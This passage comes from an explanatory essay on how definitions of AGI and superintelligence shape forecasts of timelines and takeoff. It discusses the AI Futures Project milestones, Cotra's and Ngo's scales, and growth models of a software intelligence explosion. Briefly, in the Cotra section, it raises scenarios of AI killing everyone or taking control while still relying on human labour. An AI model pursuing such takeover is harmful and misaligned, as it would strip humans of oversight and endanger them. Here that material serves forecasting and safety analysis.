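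This is good advice, but her milestones are also vague. "As adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans, and "fully automated" research may or may not include deciding what to research. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence are already appearing. A less drastic remedy would be to name the scale, since "Competent AGI on the DeepMind scale" and "57 percent on Hendrycks's test" are both precise enough to argue about. The trouble comes mainly from saying "AGI" without saying whose definition is meant, as Huang did, and people who won't add four words to a familiar term may not adopt a new one either. Still, Toner is right that a listener learns very little from "AGI" alone, because some definitions include a chatbot from 2023 and others would exclude a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis.

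In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even an agreed definition of AGI wouldn't help much, because no threshold of ability brings sudden effects. A nuclear test is a milestone because anybody can see that it worked and the consequences are immediate. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses and governments would have no new reason to act differently. New technology changes an economy only as organisations learn to use it, which usually takes decades. If AGI is defined by those economic effects, people can recognise it only long after it has been built.

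The reaction to Astra fits this well. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 2 percent on the first day of trading after Huang's post. Halperin thinks real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates are a better guide than shares, because each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly one point to them. Expected growth of 10 percent a year would push them to around 10 percent. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra hardly moved them. Halperin also cites work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. This is evidence about what investors expect, and they could be wrong. Rates could also stay low if a machine were very able but companies were slow to adopt it.

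But the argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around a new system because of regulators, unions and old software. An AI laboratory can start using its new model the day it finishes training, and its staff are unusually willing to change how they work. If there is a level of ability at which a model greatly speeds up the making of its successor, the effect would appear in the laboratory long before it appeared in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research is also limited by chips and slow experiments, and that the speed-up may be as gradual as adoption elsewhere. The threshold would then be hard to date, but people outside the laboratory would still want to know when a model was getting close to it.

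## How the choice of milestone changes forecasts of takeoff

Takeoff is the period from a chosen starting milestone to superintelligence. Suppose AI passes the average adult in 2025, the typical professional in 2026 and the best expert in every field in 2029, and becomes superintelligent in 2030. Three people who agree on all four dates could still report takeoffs of five, four and one years if each starts from a different milestone.

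| What the speaker means by AGI | Year of AGI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| As able as the average adult | 2025 | 5 years |
| As able as the typical professional | 2026 | 4 years |
| As able as the best expert in every field | 2029 | 1 year |

The first speaker expects AGI soonest and the third expects the fastest takeoff because they use different milestones, though the machines are the same in every row. If the three speakers debate whether takeoff will be fast or slow, they will seem to disagree about how machines improve. A minister who hears only the third forecast may think there is nothing to prepare for until 2029, although by then the machines will have been able to do a typical professional's work for three years.

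The choice of milestone makes the largest proportional difference to the time left when the milestones are near in time. At the start of 2024, a forecaster in this example would be about one year from the first milestone and five from the last. Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, which is the time by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived.

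### From an automated coder to an AI that beats the experts

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a series of milestones instead of a single AGI date.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
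| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Its lead over an SAR is twice an SAR's lead over the company's median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions describe a choice an employer could face. An AI can be an automated coder while people are still better at some parts of the job, as long as the company would rather lose the people than the AI. The SAR has to compete with the best researchers, so it applies the human-competitive standard to one profession. This is close to what Good's argument requires. TED-AI extends the standard to nearly everything, and the group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

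*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presented the group's new model that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Press coverage can easily obscure which milestone a date refers to. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that his prediction would now be "around 2030", but did not make clear what he expected then. Further down, it gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029 at the time, so he was probably talking about coding.

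The dates then moved earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These are two of the authors' medians for the automated coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

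In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed both the headline milestone and the dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought an SAR would likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic.

Kokotajlo's forecast changed more than the dates alone would suggest, because they are for different milestones. His August date of November 2027 was for automating coding, while the new forecast of 2027 is for automating all of AI research. He had previously given even odds that the SAR would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median for it had been about 2030. In January, Lifland's median for TED-AI had been as late as 2035.

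The forecasts' conditions had changed too. In August, the AI Futures Project explained that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Since then, it has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects a pause could accept all of its reasoning and still give a much later date.

The two November forecasts together imply a short gap between the milestones. A TED-AI could do AI research, so if one arrives before 2028, an SAR almost certainly will too. A forecaster who gives the SAR an 80 percent chance of arriving by then and TED-AI a 50 percent chance must think that, if the SAR arrives in time, there is a five-in-eight chance that TED-AI will follow before the end of 2027. Measured from the SAR, this takeoff would last months. AI Futures forecasts more often start at the automated coder, which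 adds the time it takes to get from automating coding to automating the rest of research.

The last step is also somewhat loose. The November update describes TED-AI both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work. Most white-collar workers aren't top experts, so an AI might be able to automate their work without outperforming top experts.

How much a stricter definition delays a milestone depends on how fast AI is improving. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. (His own forecast was earlier, partly because his full model lets progress accelerate.)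 If the threshold were a 32-fold speed-up instead, the gain would have to reach 31, which would take less than four extra months. If the gain doubled only once a year, the same change would add more than eight months.

Forecasters also get different dates for the same milestone by using different methods. Lifland and Halstead's group extrapolated the SAR in several ways and got dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from their full model, after they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. The latest came from extending the trend in AI company employees' reports of how much faster they worked.

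### Every task or every occupation

Differences in wording had a far larger effect on forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

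This 69-year gap is odd because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap, at least for respondents who followed the instructions, because the survey asked about feasibility. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, like translating a page, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon or a priest is responsible for. The questions about occupations also began with particular jobs, which may have brought the hard cases to mind.

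Earlier surveys also found a large gap. The 2022 survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, and the first survey, in 2016, also put the two dates more than 70 years apart. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the date for tasks moved by 13 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks in 2023 moved the answer more than five times as far. These figures are now out of date, since the respondents hadn't seen reasoning models or coding agents that work for hours. But quoting "what AI researchers expect" from such a survey is still ambiguous without specifying which question they answered.

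Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts adoption separately from AGI, which it defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. In June 2026, it gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2034. It also gave a 50 percent chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually *does* half of those jobs, would be shorter than ten years. The important date could therefore be years after AGI for someone who cares about unemployment, but well before it for someone who cares about AI research.

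### Starting at 20 percent

In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to the point when it could do all of them. His starting point comes before AI matches any person overall. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020, so a task keeps its weight when automation makes it cheap. His best guess was that takeoff would last about three years, based on a model of how AI's work feeds back into its own development.

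He also thought that going from AI that can do all cognitive tasks to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. The same forecast can therefore honestly be reported as a takeoff of about three years or of less than one, depending on the starting point. The earlier starting point is useful in practice because AI that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work should have effects that people notice while there is still time to respond. But it is harder to date exactly, since somebody has to divide the economy into tasks and decide what counts as "readily".

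Forecasters can also skip the starting milestone and forecast the endpoint from today. Lifland and Halstead's group did this in November using a toy model by Davidson, which predicted superintelligence in about a year if improvements in software alone can sustain an explosion. Readers can understand that forecast without deciding whether current models are AGI, but they need to know what "superintelligence" means.

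### The first system to match people at everything

An old diagram in writing about human-level AI shows why a demanding definition of AGI leaves so little takeoff to come. A circle marks human level, with a spoke for each kind of ability. A machine's abilities form a jagged shape that starts inside the circle and grows. Its longest points soon cross the circle while other parts remain well inside. By the time the deepest dent reaches the circle, most of the shape is far outside it, so the first system to reach human level at everything is already superhuman at most things. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar even of an AGI that only has to match the median human at most tasks.

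To put invented numbers on the diagram, suppose that AI reaches human level at one more of ten abilities each year from 2021 to 2030, and that each ability takes three more years to get far beyond the best human. If an AGI has to match people at six of the ten, it arrives in 2026. If it has to match them at all ten, it arrives in 2030, when seven of its abilities are already far beyond the best human. If superintelligence requires nine abilities at that level, it arrives in 2032 under either definition of AGI, so takeoff lasts six years under the first definition and two under the second.

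If an ability takes only six months to go from human level to far beyond the best human, nine of the ten abilities will be there in 2029, before the tenth has reached human level. The machine would then be superintelligent in "practically every field" before it was an AGI, and the length of the takeoff, measured from AGI to superintelligence, would be negative.

Progress in this example is steady, with one ability reaching human level each year. A forecast of a short takeoff therefore isn't enough to show that the forecaster expects an explosion, because they may be measuring from a late milestone.

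The demanding definition starts takeoff late, but that start marks a real change only when the last abilities machines acquire are ones that further progress depends on. If the last missing ability is judging experimental results, research may speed up sharply once machines acquire it, which is why an SAR has to replace human researchers even at the tasks that would otherwise hold up progress. But AI research will hardly change on the day a machine learns to fold laundry, even if that was the last ability missing.

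### Where takeoff ends

The endpoint can vary as much as the start. The AI Futures Project's superintelligence has to be much better than the best individual humans, whereas Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform groups of experts as large as a whole research field. They chose this higher standard because a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so it is hard to say whether to compare it with one person or many.

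Suppose that the machines in the first example are far beyond the best individuals in 2030 but don't outperform a research field until 2033.

| Start of takeoff | Ends far above the best individuals (2030) | Ends above a research field (2033) |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult (2025) | 5 years | 8 years |
| Typical professional (2026) | 4 years | 7 years |
| Best expert in every field (2029) | 1 year | 4 years |

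The longest of these takeoffs is eight times the shortest. How much longer it would actually take depends partly on how many copies people can run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, because chips get better, companies buy more of them and algorithms become more efficient. At that rate, a laboratory that could run only one copy of its first AGI would need about four years before it could run ten thousand. A laboratory that could run ten thousand on the first day would skip that wait, but copies of a system at the median human level still wouldn't be experts.

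Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. This definition might be much harder to meet, because people could keep contributing with AI's help for a long time. They decided against it partly because it encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete, when somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people want. No real computer can reach the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, which they call universal AI, so a takeoff that had to end there would never finish.

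Other writers put the endpoint much earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that "superintelligence" that can fully automate AI research, such as an SAR, could arrive in 2027. By that usage, takeoff ends at a milestone from which other people start measuring it. He thinks an SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, so he also disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the facts, but by less than comparing his "superintelligence" with theirs would suggest.

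### Cotra: what would happen without people

Cotra's milestones depend on what would happen to an industry's output if either the people or the machines stopped working, so nobody has to decide which human a machine resembles.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output would collapse, but not to zero |
| Parity | Losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people |
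| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left |

Farm machinery doesn't meet even the first standard. Farm output would fall to zero without people, though it would probably also fall by well over 90 percent without the machines. As Cotra notes, the two losses don't have to add up to 100 percent, so her approach avoids dividing the credit for joint work, as Bostrom's crossover requires. Testing for parity only requires comparing the two losses. The AI Futures Project's automated coder is, in effect, parity in coding. Chess has reached supremacy, since adding a human partner now raises costs without improving play.

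The milestones can be made stricter or looser. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point when firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent. She calls that figure arbitrary and places the milestone somewhat beyond parity.

She applies the three tests to AI research and to AI production (which includes chips, factories and power stations), giving six milestones. In April 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't have been very surprised if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy would follow within one more. Takeoff to supremacy would then last roughly three years from adequacy but no more than one from parity, so forecasters still need to state where they start measuring, even with these clearer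 milestones. Adequacy is also hard to observe. No company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it, so the milestone could pass without anyone noticing.

Cotra had proposed a starker milestone in Planned Obsolescence that January, a *self-sufficient AI population*. This is a set of AI systems, with the robots, factories and power supply they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines would have to repair power lines, mine quartz and make chips, and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out. She wanted to avoid phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks", which people interpret very differently.

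The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, so an AI that could run every power station doesn't count if people still run them. Cotra regards this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important. The milestone is also directly relevant to the risk of AI killing everyone, because machines that did so before they were self-sufficient would soon stop working. She acknowledges that it would be a poor warning of AI takeover in general, because AI might take control while still relying on people for physical work.

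*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the large variation in public AGI forecasts almost entirely to people confusing different levels of ability, rather than disagreeing about the pace of progress. Cotra's milestone, self-sufficient AI, is a good test of this claim because it leaves much less room for confusion. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Lee has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, and he thinks practical obstacles make anything in the physical world take much longer than software. He and Cotra are forecasting the same milestone, yet their timelines differ by a factor of at least five. The AI Futures forecasters were also more than two years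 apart on the automated coder in August, although they shared a definition and a model. Unclear definitions therefore explain some of the variation in forecasts, but forecasters also disagree substantially about the pace of progress.

### Ngo: how long a task takes

In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed grading AGI by task length instead of using a single threshold. A system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do them. A 1-hour AGI has to sit exams and diagnose patients, a 1-day AGI has to negotiate business deals and review scientific papers, and a 1-month AGI has to found a company or supervise a large project. Ngo thinks that a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts.

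Ngo compares machines with experts because most people have little experience of most tasks. Beating "most humans" at chess means little if most humans have never learned to play. His scale also lets forecasters say exactly where they start measuring a takeoff, such as at 1-day AGI or 1-year AGI. If two forecasts said only "from AGI", readers could miss that they start at different points.

Ngo expects the pattern in the old diagram to hold for time as well. He thinks that by the time AI can beat experts at tasks that take 100 hours, it will be far better than any human at tasks that take one hour. Adding the number of people, *n*, puts the endpoint, superintelligence, on the same scale. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together for time *t*, and Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.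 Genewein and colleagues' standard is roughly tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which is thousands of times less human effort.

The scale still relies on "most tasks" and "most experts", and it ignores how much computing power the machine uses. Forecasters also have to decide what task length corresponds to the ability they care about. A related measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of the longest software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The AI Futures Project wasn't sure what horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he then estimated, that change alone makes the forecast date for an automated coder about six months earlier.

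## Growth models: what the starting system must be able to do

Kokotajlo could cut his requirement for an automated coder from three years to one because nobody knows what a system must be able to do before AI research speeds up sharply. Researchers who build growth models assume a system with certain abilities, then calculate whether its work would make progress accelerate or die away.

One such starting system is ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define it as AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at the companies building the most advanced AI. The definition is functional, so a system that was hopeless at everything except machine learning could qualify. It doesn't mention an average adult or a genius, but the word "any" still implies a human standard, because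 the remote workers at these companies include some of the best AI researchers in the world.

Eth and Davidson then ask what happens if nobody adds more chips. A *software intelligence explosion* would occur if AI progress still accelerated through better software alone. They focus on software because chip factories take years to build, while a better algorithm can run on existing machines immediately.

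The starting workforce could be very large. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that could train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson expected the number to rise to many millions within a few years. They thought the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that ASARA might cut the doubling time to a month or two. They wanted to know whether it would then keep getting shorter.

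### The test for a software explosion

A toy model starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling allows four, and so on. Later doublings need more papers because the easy ideas have already been found.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months each doubling takes |
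|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Steady exponential growth | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in every row. Progress accelerates if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time. In the last row, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

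Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson measure the *returns to software research*, which is the number of times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. Returns above 1 lead to an explosion, and returns below 1 to a fizzle. Suppose the first doubling after ASARA takes a month. With returns of 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days. With returns of 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even this fizzle could be alarming, because software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year, roughly as fast as the best AI systems were improving in 2025 with the help of new chips.

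Returns can be measured before ASARA exists, using the research people have already done. The research group Epoch AI had estimated 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised the estimate to between 1 and 4 because Epoch's figures left out some kinds of progress, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past discoveries were made while computing power was growing quickly, and some may have been easy to find only because nobody had worked at that scale before. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 percent if ASARA arrives, hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes to slow it down.

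The adjustments matter more here than the data. Each is a rough guess that could change the answer by a factor of two, and the measured values already fall on both sides of 1. A range of 30 to 60 percent seems about as precise as this evidence allows.

### Ord's equation

Ord gives the mathematics in a more general form in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let *A* be the efficiency of the AI, *C* the computing power it has for research, and *L* the amount of research labour it supplies. Then

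*L* = *C* × *A*

because twice the efficiency, like twice the chips, buys twice as many AI researchers. A standard equation from the economist Charles Jones gives the speed of progress:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *δ* is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Substituting *C* × *A* for *L* gives

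d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If computing power is constant, everything in front of *A* is just a number, *k*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

So *r* is greater than 1 whenever *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, when the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a month, ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by 1,024, take the following times:

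| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 months |

At *r* = 1.2 the curve would reach infinity after 7.7 months. At *r* = 0.8 it never would, and the eleventh doubling alone takes four months. Yet all three curves rise a thousandfold in under two years. Over that range, the "explosion" is three or four times faster than the "fizzle", and a government might find either too fast to handle.

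Eth and Davidson also use the letter *r*, but for the returns to software research, which are *λ*/*β* in the symbols above, rather than for Ord's exponent. Both quantities equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*, so either can be used to tell whether there is an explosion, but they are not interchangeable when calculating how quickly growth accelerates. If *λ* is 1, returns of 3 correspond to an exponent of only 1.67. Somebody who put 3 into Ord's equation would conclude that each doubling took 25 percent as long as the last, when the correct figure is 63 percent.

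### Where human parity comes in

These equations have no term for how good a researcher the AI is. *L* = *C* × *A* is only the number of workers, so the models require the assumption that each worker can already do research as well as a human.

Because the standard equation treats research as a single quantity of labour, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. A thousand students might write more code than Radford, but it doesn't follow that any of them would have thought of training a GPT.

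The premise sets a weaker requirement for cost than for quality. Eth and Davidson allow that the first ASARA might need to think for thousands of seconds to produce what a human expert produces in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, calling AI research automatable once AI can make improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers *at equal cost*. A system that costs a thousand times as much as human researchers for the same work could therefore be an ASARA and still fail this test. It would need ten doublings of efficiency to pass, which would take five years at one doubling every six months, or ten months at one a month.

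### What if people still have to do part of the work?

The research team whose AI copies took over its coding still had to wait for people to do everything else. In general, if AI does a fraction *f* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the greatest possible speed-up is

1/(1 − *f*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Making the AI a million times better at its own share of the work doesn't raise the limit.

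This is the strongest quantitative argument for a human-competitive standard. As long as *f* stays below 1, research hits a ceiling and the growth equation no longer applies. The last tasks AI takes over will probably be those where leading researchers are hardest to replace, such as deciding what to try next, so AI has to become competitive with those researchers before the ceiling disappears. Like Good's argument, this one applies only to AI research.

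The *AI 2027* milestones include this requirement. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of that scenario, contains the suggestion that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant ability.

One reply is that a laboratory can rearrange the work. Eth and Davidson point out that once AI does 95 percent of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the last 5 percent, which would then get 20 times as much effort as before. But the ceiling, 1/(1 − 0.95), is also 20, so moving the researchers lets a laboratory reach the ceiling without raising it.

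A better reply is that the laboratory can use more of what AI does well and so need less of what it does badly. If AI has poor judgement about which large experiment to run, it could run thousands of small ones and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Tadepalli's model makes it possible to say how much this kind of brute force could help. It uses a number, *σ*, for how easily one research task can stand in for another, and the ceiling becomes

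1/(1 − *f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

If no substitution is possible, *σ* is 0 and this is Amdahl's law again. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if *σ* = 0 | Ceiling if *σ* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 95% | 20 times | about 2,200 times |

These are ceilings that research would approach only with unlimited AI labour. Still, the right-hand column makes human parity look much less necessary. Hardly anything is known about *σ* in AI research, so the bottleneck argument could be nearly decisive or fairly weak, depending on its value. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, and studies of how well computing power can replace AI researchers disagree about whether it can do so at all.

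### An explosion without full automation

The ceiling also rises if AI keeps taking over more of the tasks. Tadepalli shows that an explosion can happen even if people always have something left to do, provided AI's *capability* (the share of research tasks it can do at all) and *efficiency* (the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks) both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability does, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

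He calculates one rate of return for capability and another for efficiency, and both have to be above 1. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do until then. After he removes progress from bigger training runs, the return on capability is 3.45. The return on efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold.

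Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with varied assumptions, and in 49 percent of them both returns were above 1. He warns that this is only the share of simulations based on the range of published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

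If he is right, the starting system can be worse than the best researchers at some things, as long as it is good enough for its successors to close those gaps quickly. But the capability estimate depends on measuring a task's difficulty by its length. In the model, an AI that can do a ten-hour task can do every shorter one. Yet an expert might need a minute to see that a surprising result is a mistake, while an AI that can do a week-long programming task might not see it at all. If there are enough tasks like this, the human share will stop shrinking and the ceiling will stay where it is. Ord raises the related concern that METR's measure could in principle go to infinity while a system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

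Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, goes further, arguing that the threshold need not fall at any particular level of ability. He divides how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research by how much harder the next improvement has become. If the ratio is above 1, gains build on themselves, much as they do when Yudkowsky's *k* is above 1. People can remain part of the process as long as they check and use the AI's work efficiently. A laboratory with a mediocre AI and an excellent testing system might therefore cross the threshold before one with a brilliant AI whose results wait to be checked.

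The threshold may also apply to several laboratories together rather than to one. Suppose that each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and, through published papers and shared tools, 0.5 at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.2, so it would make little sense to ask which of their systems was the seed AGI.

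Burtsev's ratio doesn't measure how fast AI improves. A company that doubles its spending on chips will get better AI systems sooner, but in his basic model this leaves the ratio unchanged. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice researchers have an idea, train a model, test it and only then use it to work on the next idea. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time* and shows that it matters more than anything else to whether growth has a vertical asymptote.

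If the exponent is 2, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per three-month round, *A* reaches infinity after three months under the continuous equation. If the improvement instead arrives in rounds, each adding *A*², *A* is only 2 after three months, 6 after six, 42 after nine and 1,806 after a year. *A* grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount.

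To get an asymptote, the rounds have to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If the first takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into six months, and *A* goes to infinity even if each round adds just one unit. But if no round can take less than a day, there is no asymptote, however much each round achieves.

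Ord concludes that explosive growth would normally be faster than exponential but without an asymptote. Even a continuous equation can produce such growth, for example if *A* grows at the rate *A* × log *A*. Suppose a laboratory's capabilities grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Under the usual models, they would appear to be heading for infinity in a finite time, but Ord points out that such growth can keep accelerating forever without becoming infinite.

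Eth and Davidson think training runs could get steadily shorter. If the first takes two months and each one takes 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But the laboratory would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving models, so progress would accelerate less. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that retraining might make getting from ASARA to strongly superhuman AI take up to three times as long.

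Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but without a new model it would soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the best chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generations, settle into a fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and then level off. Burtsev's basic model also caps growth. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, an advantage can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year, no matter how much research effort goes in.

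The lack of an asymptote does little to ease safety concerns. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never rose again, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

### Would the growth last?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs rapid growth to continue until machines are far more intelligent than people, and that its supporters have given too little evidence that growth would last that long. He doubts it would, because good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physical resources run out. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements in performance, as in chess.

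The chess example is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of scale. Players' ratings rise in a straight line when their odds of winning multiply by a constant factor, so Ord points out that the progress of chess programs could equally well be called exponential. Thorstad's other points don't depend on the scale, and supporters of the growth models largely accept them. Eth and Davidson agree that returns must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed set of chips can run only so good a program, but they dispute that the limit is near. They estimate that the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, and that developers will train ASARA with far more, so there should be plenty of room to learn more efficiently.

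Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after ASARA, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Even the low end is about 20 doublings. The comparison with the brain only partly supports this assumption. It suggests that a machine could learn what a person learns with much less computing, but doesn't show that researchers, human or artificial, would find out how to build such a machine before returns fell below 1.

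A sustained acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that gets steadily better at optimising AI algorithms while its other abilities, including those that matter most to the economy, improve much more slowly. ASARA is defined by a single function and needs no general ability, so its definition doesn't guarantee that the systems it builds will have any.

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that having AI do all the research would guarantee the intelligence explosion Good thought certain, because ideas could get harder to find too quickly, or computing power or data could run short. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though the figure seems to be rising.

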